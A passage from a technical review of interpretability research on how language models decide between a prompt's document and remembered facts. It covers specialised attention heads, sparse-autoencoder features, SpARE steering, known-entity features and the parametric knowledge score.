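Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, including the specialisation of the heads, but found that heads in Llama-3.1-8B were far less specialised. Clear specialisation in an older model may therefore not appear in a newer one.

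### The claim of two opposed groups

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, made the strongest claim that different attention heads serve context and memory. They first traced how information reaches the last token in GPT-2 XL by blocking that token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, over windows of nine layers. The prompts contained a statement such as "The capital of France is Rome." followed by a question about France. Information about the question arrived first, and the answer arrived in the middle to late layers.

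When the model answered "Paris" from memory, blocking its attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking its attention to "France" in the document made "Paris" less likely. The model was therefore recalling the fact partly through the document's mention of France, so a head that attends to the document may still be retrieving something from memory.

They also gave GPT-2 XL two documents, one naming Paris and one naming a false capital, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention now suggested that the model copied "Paris" from the supporting document and no longer extracted it from the country's name. This is rare evidence about which source a model uses when a document agrees with its memory, but it comes from one old model, and the two documents still contradicted each other.

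Jin and colleagues gave each head a memory score by using gradients to estimate its importance for the remembered answer, then subtracting its importance for the document's answer. They computed a corresponding score for context. They called the top 5% of heads on each score (60 of 1,200) the memory heads and the context heads. The memory heads mostly wrote the remembered answer to the last token, and the context heads mostly wrote the document's answer. They concluded that the two groups may be "mutually exclusive" when the answers conflict.

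The scoring makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. A head that is equally important for both answers scores about zero, so it is left out of both groups. The result shows that some heads matter much more for one answer than the other, but not that heads in general serve only one source.

They then built PH3, a method for controlling the model. It ranks heads by path patching, using a document in which an unknown-word marker replaces the false capital. It then zeroes the outputs of the heads that most oppose the desired answer. They ranked the heads using only questions about capitals and reused that ranking for other questions. The table shows the share of answers that came from memory before and after pruning heads to increase that share.

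| Questions | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 59.2% → 97.9% | 46.3% → 98.1% |
| Official languages | 42.2% → 74.4% | 18.8% → 73.7% |
| Countries | 37.2% → 50.9% | 52.9% → 76.9% |
| Continents | 41.5% → 53.1% | 30.9% → 90.5% |

Across eight models, pruning to favour memory raised the average share of answers from memory on capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning to favour the document raised the share from the document from 50.3% to 88.8%. Jin and colleagues take the transfer between subjects as a sign of universal memory and context heads. But all four subjects are geographical, so heads that specialise in geography would transfer too. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned heads may have other functions.

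### Heads that read the question, copy and recall

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, divided the context heads further, using larger instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. They gave the models questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage.

Their method, AttnLRP, starts from the logit of an answer and distributes it backwards through the layers. Each activation receives a relevance score, which is positive if the activation raised the logit and negative if it lowered it. Let $R^h(y)$ be the sum of the positive scores of head $h$ for answer $y$. The head's score is

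$$D_h = \mathbb E_{\text{document}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb E_{\text{no document}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{true}})\big].$$

The left-hand average covers questions paired with a passage that contains a false answer. The right-hand average covers questions the model answers correctly without a passage. The 100 highest-scoring heads are the in-context heads, and the 100 lowest-scoring are the parametric heads.

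This score, like that of Jin and colleagues, places every head on a single scale from context to memory. It also leaves out negative relevance, and Kahardipraja and colleagues say that leaving it out gives a clearer separation. A head that suppresses the document's answer, as in GPT-2 small, would be hard to find with this score.

Ablation confirmed that the models rely on these heads. Removing 20 of them from Llama lowered recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, by 14% to 64% depending on the test. Removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while removing random heads hardly changed it. Recall also fell on trivia questions that were not used to choose the heads.

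Removing the parametric heads did little harm when the model had a passage. Removing the in-context heads did some harm even without a passage, which suggests that they do more than retrieve information from documents. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads into task heads and retrieval heads. Task heads get most of their relevance from attending to the words of the question, which the model has to read with or without a passage. Retrieval heads get most of theirs from attending to the answer in the passage. Relevance to the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance to the answer peaked later. The parametric heads were mostly in the early and late layers.

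The tests of each group of heads used biographies of 4,255 people. For task and parametric heads, the tests used function vectors, which here are head outputs taken from one prompt, scaled up and inserted into another.

- They took the task heads' outputs after a question such as "At which institution was he educated?" and inserted them into another person's biography that had no question. The model should then name the second person's school.
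- They took the parametric heads' outputs after an unfinished sentence such as "John Backus was born in" and inserted them into a question about someone else. Asked for Helena Bonham Carter's occupation, Llama answered "computer scientist", which was Backus's.
- They placed the title of a poem at random in a biography and greatly increased the retrieval heads' attention to it. The model should then output the title.

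The table gives recall for the intended output, with the result for random heads in brackets.

| Model | Task heads | Parametric heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 94.8% (18.0%) | 38.8% (6.7%) | 93.5% (15.9%) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 88.5% (9.5%) | 44.0% (13.0%) | 97.0% (8.6%) |
| Gemma 2 | 88.0% (7.5%) | 34.8% (6.8%) | 87.4% (3.9%) |

These tests are more informative than ablation because they show what a group's output carries to another prompt. In the parametric test, the outputs came from a sentence about where Backus was born, yet they supplied his occupation. The heads must therefore carry several facts about a person, and the question in the new prompt determines which one the model states.

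Parametric heads may also score lower because they specialise by subject. With 50 heads, the Llama test recovered 69% of occupations but only 13% of birth dates, and with 100 heads it recovered 37% of birth dates. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that different parametric heads hold different kinds of knowledge, which fits the earlier finding of a memory head for geography.

The interventions were strong, however. The researchers multiplied some function vectors by up to 3, and they added 5 to the retrieval heads' attention scores for the title before multiplying the scores by 1,000. The tests therefore show what these heads can do, which may be more than they do in an ordinary run.

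The groups also overlap. In Gemma, some task heads had parametric scores. Using only the task heads that were also in-context heads reduced Gemma's success at producing birth dates from 99% to 22%.

Removing heads during a conflict gave less control over the answer than the function-vector results might suggest. In Llama, removing 60 in-context heads raised recall of the true answer from 9.5% to 35.1%, but removing 100 raised it only to 16.9%. The larger set probably included heads that the model needed to read the question. Removing 100 parametric heads raised recall of the passage's false answer from 68.7% to 76.4%.

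### Tracing an answer to its place in the prompt

Kahardipraja and colleagues also used the retrieval heads to find where in the passage an answer came from. For each retrieval head $h$ and answer token $t$, they computed how strongly the head writes that token at the last position:

$$s_h(t) = \operatorname{LN}(W_O^h z^h)\cdot w_t,$$

where $z^h$ is the head's output before the output matrix, $\operatorname{LN}$ is layer normalisation and $w_t$ is the token's vector in the unembedding. A linear regression then gave each head a weight $\beta_h$, so that the weighted sum of the scores predicts whether the token came from the passage or from memory. The predicted position in the prompt is

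$$\hat j = \arg\max_j \sum_h \beta_h\, s_h(t)\, A^h_j,$$

where $A^h_j$ is the head's attention to position $j$.

The probe separated passage answers from memory answers with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. It found the right token in the passage for 97% of Llama's answers, 96% of Mistral's and 84% of Gemma's. AttnLRP found the right token for 96% to 99% of answers, but it needs a backward pass.

The AUROC may overstate how well the probe identifies which source the model used. The researchers kept prompts for which both the passage's false answer and the true answer were among the ten most likely tokens, to compare the two sources on identical inputs. If the probe scored both tokens in the same run, it could succeed by detecting which token the retrieval heads were copying, regardless of which one the model gave as its answer.

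The test also used only passages with false answers. When the passage and memory agree, the retrieval heads would probably copy the answer whether or not the model's output depended on the copy. The evidence therefore supports using the method to locate a copied word more than to test which source the model used.

### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that a single attention head can serve both context and memory. When they asked Gemma-2B for capitals, it gave the true one 94.1% of the time with no document, 15.1% with one false sentence, and 1.1% with a paragraph of coherent false evidence.

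Setting the output of almost any attention or MLP layer to zero made the true answer less likely without a document and more likely with the false paragraph. Li and colleagues infer that the same component plays different roles in different settings. This is weak evidence, because the true answer starts out nearly certain without a document and nearly impossible with the false paragraph, so almost any damage would lower its probability in the first case and raise it in the second.

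Their results for single heads are more convincing. They chose the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in prompts with one false sentence, then removed the same heads in prompts with a false paragraph.

| Head removed | One sentence: document's answer | One sentence: remembered answer | Paragraph: document's answer | Paragraph: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
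| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these context heads. Jin and colleagues would have called them memory heads, because removing them made the document's answer more likely when the document was one sentence long. With a paragraph, removing two of the four had the opposite effect. The first two rows show that the probability of the document's answer still had room to rise with a paragraph, so these reversals weren't inevitable. General damage from zeroing a head could still explain part of them.

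The effects of removing heads were also not additive. With a false paragraph, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. Removing the best single head raised it to 0.12, removing the best three raised it to 0.24, and removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so a head that lowered this probability in the original model may raise it once other heads are removed.

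Li and colleagues explain how one head could serve both sources with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. The upper head's value and output weights combine two operations:

$$W_{OV} = C_3 \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,\phi(k)^\top + C_4 \sum_{s} \mu\big(G(s)\big)\,\phi(s)^\top.$$

Here $\phi$ is a token's input vector, $\mu$ is its output vector, and $G(s)$ is the remembered answer for subject $s$. The term with $C_3$ copies a word such as "Tokyo" to the output. The term with $C_4$ turns "France" into "Paris". The head attends to both words, with a score of $C_1$ for the word to copy and $C_2$ for the subject. Softmax makes its attention proportional to $e^{C_1}$ and $e^{C_2}$, so the model answers from memory when

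$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3.$$

The upper head uses the lower head's output to select which word to copy. If a researcher removes the lower head, the upper head can only recall facts. The upper head was a context head in the full model, but removing it too would now stop the model from giving the remembered answer.

Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version, that gradient descent can produce such a mixed head. The example shows that mixed heads are possible, but not that they are common. Its upper layer has only one head, which has to do both jobs, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could divide them among its 1,024 heads.

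The JuICE method avoids the interactions between removals by running the model twice. It saves the outputs of the chosen heads in an unedited run, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run. With false paragraphs on six subjects, JuICE raised Gemma's average accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%. A single-run version reached 52.7%, and PH3 reached 42.4%.

JuICE selects only heads whose effect is not in the wrong direction in any of the three settings. Its success therefore shows that some heads behave consistently, although Li and colleagues present the method as a response to heads with mixed effects.

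Tests of PH3 on other subjects give better evidence that some heads serve both context and memory. On Gemma, pruning context heads to strengthen memory lowered accuracy on questions about book authors from 73.0% to 33.3% when no document was provided. If those heads only retrieved from documents, pruning them would not have lowered accuracy there. Accuracy fell much less on LLaMA2-7B, from 81.4% to 77.8%, and rose on LLaMA3-8B.

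### Specialised or mixed

On the specialised reading, some heads copy from the document, others recall facts, and the stronger group determines the answer. The large effects of pruning and the function vectors support this. On the mixed reading, a head's role depends on the prompt and on the output of earlier heads. The reversals in Gemma and the weaker specialisation in Llama-3.1-8B support that view.

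The readings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the 100 heads at each end of a ranking can be specialised while many of the heads between them are not. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate heads serve both roles. "Mixed" can also mean that a head writes both answers on the same prompt, as in the two-layer model, or that it favours different sources on different prompts, as in the table of reversals, and each kind of mixing needs its own evidence.

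A better test would measure each head's effect on the two answers' logits separately, without subtracting one from the other. If heads are specialised, most of them should affect only one answer. The researcher would replace each head's output with its output on a matched prompt, to avoid the damage zeroing can cause, and repeat the measurement for several subjects and kinds of document. Some heads will appear to switch from affecting one answer to affecting the other by chance, so the researcher should compare the number of switches between kinds of document with the number between two random halves of the documents of one kind.

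On present evidence, a minority of heads probably specialise strongly in one source, while many contribute to both. The specialised memory heads also seem to divide by subject, which would explain why heads found on capitals work well for languages but less reliably for authors.

### Delivering an answer or selecting its source

An attention head can deliver content by writing "Tokyo" or "Paris" to the last token. It can select the source by determining which of these contributions prevails. It can also record the source by carrying information about where the answer came from, whether or not later components use it. A head with a large effect on the answer could be delivering content or selecting the source.

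| Study | Heads | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Memory head | Delivery of geographical facts, perhaps with suppression of copying |
| Ortu and colleagues | Heads that favour the true answer | Suppression of the document's word |
| Jin and colleagues | Memory and context heads | Delivery from each source |
| Kahardipraja and colleagues | Parametric and retrieval heads | Delivery from each source |
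| Kahardipraja and colleagues | Task heads | Delivery of the question being asked |
| Li and colleagues | Heads that change sides | An effect on the choice, by an unknown route |

Suppression comes closest to selection, because it removes one candidate answer and leaves the other. But a head that suppresses every copied word doesn't select between sources, even if it often changes which source determines the answer. The retrieval-head probe detects a kind of record of the answer's source, but that record may be only the copying itself.

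Language models may have no separate component that chooses between context and memory. Jin and colleagues place the conflict at the point where the outputs of memory and context heads meet, and in the two-layer model the answer depends only on which contribution is larger. Patching results from Minder and colleagues suggest instead that the choice happens earlier, in the middle layers, but their prompts stated which source to use, so those layers may have been passing on that instruction.

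Task heads are a natural place to look for such a decision because they attend to the question and are most active in the middle layers. Kahardipraja and colleagues showed that these heads can transfer a question to another prompt, but not that they can transfer a preference for a source. The transfer test from France to *Hamlet* described earlier could check whether they can.

Conflicts between memorized claims would provide another test. If a model learned two contradictory claims in training and the prompt contains no document, retrieval heads have no answer to copy. A head that selects between document and memory should then have little effect on which claim the model gives, but a head that compares candidate answers from any source should still affect the choice.

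## Finding source features in MLP layers with sparse autoencoders

Once attention heads bring both "Tokyo" and "Paris" to the last token, an MLP layer there could produce a signal that the two answers disagree. Patching the whole layer would show that it affects the answer, but not which part of its output is responsible. Single neurons are hard to use as smaller units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break activations into finer parts.

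### Dividing an activation into features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the active features back together. For an activation $h$,

$$f(h) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. The function $\sigma$ sets most feature activations to zero. An SAE has far more features than the activation has numbers. One for Llama-3-8B, for example, has 131,072 features for 4,096 numbers. In the simplest version, training minimises

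$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many features at once. Other versions use a learned threshold for each feature or keep only the $k$ largest activations.

The reconstruction is never perfect. With the error $\epsilon(h) = h - \hat h$ included, the decomposition is exact:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + \epsilon(h).$$

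*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAE reconstruction error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. That may not be small compared with a source signal. If the source of the answer accounts for 1% of the variance, an SAE can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error and avoid the sparsity penalty for another active feature.

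### Where to train the autoencoder

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output describes what that layer adds to the residual stream at one position, and an SAE trained on an attention layer's output describes what the heads add there. The residual stream after layer 15 contains both outputs along with everything earlier layers added, so a feature found there need not come from layer 15's MLP.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared sites in Gemma 2 models by removing highly active features while the models recalled facts. Removing "post-MLP" features had the largest effect. Despite their name, these are residual-stream features. The table gives the relative drop in the probability of the right answer.

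| What they removed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP layer | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Features of the MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| MLP neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 |

On MLP activations, SAE features also did better than other ways of choosing directions. In the 2B model, the drop was 0.73 for SAE features, 0.58 for independent component analysis, 0.45 for principal component analysis and 0.05 for random directions. But these tests replace an activation with a reconstruction, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction error. The gap between the two residual-stream sites is surprisingly large given that only one MLP update separates them, and differences in autoencoder quality may explain it.

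The two studies most relevant to answer sources both used the residual stream. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* introduces SpARE, a method for steering a model to answer from the document or from memory. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used attention heads instead when they evaluated SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

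| Study | Models | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | MLP activations, and residual stream before and after the MLP layer |
| Makelov and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Outputs, queries, keys and values of chosen attention heads |
| SpARE | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 9B | Residual stream at the last token of the prompt |
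| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, mainly at the last token of the name |

A researcher can still estimate where a residual-stream feature comes from. The feature's input is $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and $h$ is the residual-stream vector. This input splits into contributions from the heads and MLP layers, as the stream does. Comparing these contributions between runs where the model answers from context and runs where it answers from memory shows whether heads or MLP layers produced the difference, though the comparison measures only direct effects.

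### The search for source features

The search resembles the one for attention heads, but with many more candidates.

1. Choose a site and a token position, collect context and memory runs, and set some relations aside.
2. Encode the activations and rank the features.
3. Ablate or patch the top features on the relations set aside, and measure the change in the logit difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris".
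4. Patch the error term in the same way.
5. Repeat the test with random features that are active about as often, and with the mean-difference direction, using edits of the same length.

Researchers rank features by one of three scores. The simplest is the difference between a feature's average activation in context runs and in memory runs. Another is mutual information, the number of bits by which the feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the source $Y$:

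$$I(f_i; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid f_i).$$

The two can disagree completely, as these invented features show.

| Feature (invented) | In context runs | In memory runs | Difference in averages | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 80% of runs, otherwise 0 | 3 in 20% of runs, otherwise 0 | 1.8 | 0.28 bits |
| B | 30 in 10% of runs, otherwise 0 | Always 0 | 3.0 | 0.05 bits |
| C | Always 3 | 0 or 6, equally often | 0 | 1 bit |

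Ranking by averages puts B first and C last, and ranking by mutual information does the reverse. Neither score shows whether the model uses a feature. Both also miss a feature whose effect changes sign between capital and author questions if pooling the questions gives it the same distribution in both groups.

An estimate of causal effect avoids that problem by working with pairs of runs. For a donor $D$ and a recipient $R$, the attribution-patching estimate is

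$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = (f_i^D - f_i^R)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_h \text{LD}\big).$$

Marks and colleagues found this estimate accurate except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it was too low. They therefore averaged gradients over ten points between the two activations, which is more accurate but slower.

When patching the chosen features, the researcher should change the original activation instead of replacing it with a reconstruction:

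$$h' = h + (f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i)\,d_i.$$

This leaves the error term in place, so any change in the answer comes from the feature.

A mean-difference direction is useful here for more than comparison, because the features divide it into parts:

$$\mu_C - \mu_M = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,C} - \bar f_i^{\,M}\big)\,d_i + \big(\bar\epsilon_C - \bar\epsilon_M\big).$$

The largest terms could show that a source direction consists mostly of repeated words or familiar names. If the SAE's error accounts for most of the direction, the SAE doesn't capture the difference. In the work of Tiwari and colleagues, the error accounted for most of the cheating probe's score.

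Features ranked by how differently they activate on two groups of text need particular care. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that earlier work selected for being more active on reasoning text, and concludes that many of them respond to recurring wording. An SAE can represent a frequent cue with one feature, but a process spread over many directions takes more features, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the SAE may suppress it. A feature for "according to the passage" could therefore rank above any feature that affects which source the model uses.

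### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues combined estimates of features' causal effects with estimates of how features affect one another, and called the resulting networks sparse feature circuits. They also treated each error term as a node. In the main test, Pythia-70M had to choose between singular and plural verbs, for example after "The teacher" or "The teachers".

They measured how well a circuit $K$ reproduces the model by setting everything outside it to its average value:

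$$F(K) = \frac{m(K) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the right verb, and $\varnothing$ means that every node has its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because each error node is a whole vector.

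An average can also make a circuit look better than it is. An informal replication on Gemma 2 2B found a circuit of about 1,000 nodes with an average $F$ of 0.83. On only the prompts where the model was confident, the average fell to 0.53, because the circuit worked on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. In a search for source features, a circuit could similarly work for prompts about capitals but not for prompts about authors.

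Another experiment suggests how features could improve a source probe. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read descriptions of the features the classifier relied on and removed those related to gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining. Probes trained on AttriWiki relied partly on whether the answer repeated a word from the passage. Removing repetition features in the same way could show how well the probes work without that clue.

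### SpARE

SpARE is the most direct attempt to use SAE features to control which source a model uses, and comes from the group that had found conflict signals in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. The researchers gave models questions with passages that contradicted the remembered answer, and grouped the runs by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. They then encoded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

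They ranked the features in each layer by mutual information with the source and kept the top features that together held 7% of the total mutual information on Llama-3-8B, 6% on Llama-2-7B and 1% on Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, these were fewer than 0.05% of the features in the edited layers. They labelled a feature as a context feature if its average activation was higher in context runs, and as a memory feature otherwise. The labels again depend on averages, so a feature like C in the invented table would rank first but have no meaningful label.

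To steer towards memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features:

$$h' = h + \alpha\left(\sum_{i \in \text{memory}} \max\big(\bar f_i^{\,M} - f_i,\, 0\big)\, d_i - \sum_{i \in \text{context}} \min\big(f_i,\, \bar f_i^{\,C}\big)\, d_i\right).$$

Suppose a context feature has an average activation of 3 in context runs. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula subtracts 3 if the feature's current activation is 5, and 1 if it is 1. For a memory feature with an average of 4, the formula adds 3 if the current activation is 1, and nothing if it is 6. On Llama-3-8B the researchers used $\alpha = 2$, which doubles these changes, so a context feature with an activation of 1 loses 2 and ends up below zero. Steering towards the document reverses the roles of the two groups, reducing memory features and increasing context features.

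They edited four neighbouring layers in each Llama model (13 to 16 in Llama-3-8B) and six layers in Gemma. Each prompt included three worked examples whose passages agreed with the model's memory, so the examples didn't indicate which source to prefer. The table gives exact-match accuracy on NQSwap, a question set whose passages contain a substitute answer. The mean-difference method is ActAdd, which adds the average activation for one source and subtracts the average for the other. Contrastive decoding compares the model's output with and without the passage and exaggerates or reverses the passage's effect.

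| Goal and model | No steering | Mean difference | Contrastive decoding | Worked examples of the desired behaviour | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, Llama-3-8B | 26.6% | 37.9% | 33.7% | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| Memory, Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% | 43.8% |
| Memory, Gemma 2 9B | 26.3% | 27.7% | 41.2% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Document, Llama-3-8B | 42.7% | 51.9% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
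| Document, Llama-2-7B | 41.7% | 47.5% | 54.7% | 63.3% | 69.3% |
| Document, Gemma 2 9B | 46.0% | 46.9% | 63.1% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

The paper summarises SpARE's advantage as about 10% over other ways of editing activations and 15% over contrastive decoding. Its full results also include Macnoise, another set of questions with conflicting passages. Averaged over both sets, all three models and both goals, SpARE was about 12 percentage points ahead of the best competing edit in each case and about 11 ahead of the better contrastive method. The margin varies widely, and when Llama-2-7B was steered towards the document on Macnoise, SpARE scored 87.3% and a method that replaces the activation with an average one scored 86.9%.

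SpARE beats the mean difference by about 16 points on average, but this doesn't show that SAE features are better than a single direction. SpARE edits several layers at once, while the competing methods seem to have edited one. SpARE also adjusts the edit to each prompt, and when it used fixed amounts instead, the results were close to those without steering. A fairer comparison would also adjust the mean-difference edit to each prompt, by moving each run's coordinate along that direction to the average for the desired source.

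Using only half of the edit was worse than not steering. Adding the desired features without removing the others lowered accuracy, and removing features without adding any reduced it to 0% for both sources. Some of the context features probably carry information the model needs to answer at all, because if they only favoured the document, removing them should have left the model able to answer from memory. The SpARE paper instead interprets the 0% result as a sign that its method removes the behaviour effectively.

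Some evidence suggests that SpARE reproduces a natural state. After an edit towards the document at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the residual stream became more concentrated in a few coordinates from layer 19, as it does when the unedited model answers from the document. After an edit towards memory, the conflict probe immediately became less accurate. The later concentration could result from preparing a particular answer, so it's weak evidence that the edited features determine which source the model uses.

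### Features for known and unknown names

A feature can affect a model's factual answers without representing their source. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, without supplying a document. They called a name known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and unknown if all the model's answers about it were wrong. For each SAE feature, they subtracted how often it was active on unknown names from how often it was active on known ones.

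To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and discarded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features affected whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%, far more than ten random features did. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a fictitious player. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have reused a signal the base model already had.

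The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary runs. A separate edit supports them, in which Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The features also affect the heads that retrieve facts. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20 move facts from a name to the last token, and they attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction at the last token of a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, and adding the known-name direction increased it. The model may first classify a name as known or unknown, which then affects how strongly it retrieves facts about that name.

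This information indicates whether a memory is available, not whether the model uses it. In the France example, a feature that indicates a familiar country should be active at "France" whether the model then answers "Paris" from memory or "Tokyo" from the document. The feature doesn't establish that the particular fact is available, since a model can recognise a film without being able to name its director. But a source probe could easily pick up such a feature, because models tend to answer from memory about familiar subjects.

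How easily a model can recall a fact may also influence whether it answers from memory or from the prompt. A researcher could test this by adding the unknown-name direction at "France" in a conflict prompt and checking whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo". If it did, weaker recall would be enough to change the source of the answer, without a separate feature that represents the choice.

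### The parametric knowledge score

Some researchers measure what MLP layers contribute without an SAE. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, introduced the parametric knowledge score to detect answers that contradict or go beyond a correct document. For each layer, they apply layer normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream just before and just after the MLP layer, which gives two distributions over next words, $p$ and $q$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

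$$\text{PKS} = \tfrac12 \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{r_v} + \tfrac12 \sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{r_v}, \qquad r = \tfrac12(p + q).$$

The score is zero if the MLP layer doesn't change the distribution and grows with the size of the change. Averaging it over the tokens of a response gives a score for the whole response.

Sun and colleagues applied the score to Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a set of responses in which people had marked unsupported statements. In later layers, the score was significantly higher for responses with such statements, although the differences were so small that the paper plots them multiplied by ten million. Correct responses were also less likely when the researchers amplified the output of the later MLP layers most correlated with errors than when they amplified other MLP layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers add too much memorized knowledge to the residual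 stream, but they describe the score as an intuitive proxy that may not be exact.

The score's main weakness is that it has no sign. Suppose "Tokyo" and "Paris" each have a probability of 0.5 before the MLP layer. The score is 0.15 bits whether the layer raises "Paris" or "Tokyo" to 0.9. An MLP layer can also strengthen a word that attention has just copied from the document, so a high score doesn't establish that the added information came from memory. The labels don't establish the source either, because an unsupported statement can be a guess, and an answer recalled from memory can agree with the document.

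Later studies interpret the score differently. Liu and colleagues expected high scores to accompany confident, correct answers when there was no document. When they subtracted a scaled version of the score from a measure of reliance on context, the result distinguished correct from incorrect documents better than the model's stated confidence did. *FACTUM* (2026), which looks for false citations, calls the conversion of intermediate activations into word distributions unreliable and measures the length of the MLP update instead. It hypothesises that a large update during a citation means that the model's memory confirms the document, which is nearly the opposite of *ReDeEP*'s interpretation. Like the original score, the length has no sign, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

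The best evidence that the score responds to stored knowledge comes from changing that knowledge. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examined a method that trains document content into Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights. The score was higher than in the unmodified model, mainly in layers that the paper associates with combining meaning at a high level. But extra training could make MLP updates larger whatever the model learned, so the comparison also needs a model trained on unrelated documents.

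Other detectors combine the parametric score with a measure of context. *InterpDetect* (2025) computes both for passages, because scoring every token is slow and doesn't fully capture the context. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) pairs the parametric score with a new context score and can compute both in a single run of the model. Such detectors can help find errors even if neither score measures source use.

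### One direction or many features

For comparison, researchers have tested whether a model's ability to notice a change in its own activations depends on a single direction. In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Some of the 500 concepts were much easier to detect than others.

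The mean-difference direction is the difference between the average vectors of detected and undetected concepts. For detected concepts, the model noticed the injection 66.1% of the time. Replacing the part of the vector along this direction with a value typical of undetected concepts lowered the rate to 39.0%, and replacing the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%. The direction therefore affected detection, but the rest of the vector affected it about as much.

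Another test gave evidence that no single linear direction explains detection. The researchers injected the difference between two concept vectors, then the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of pairs drawn from detected concepts.

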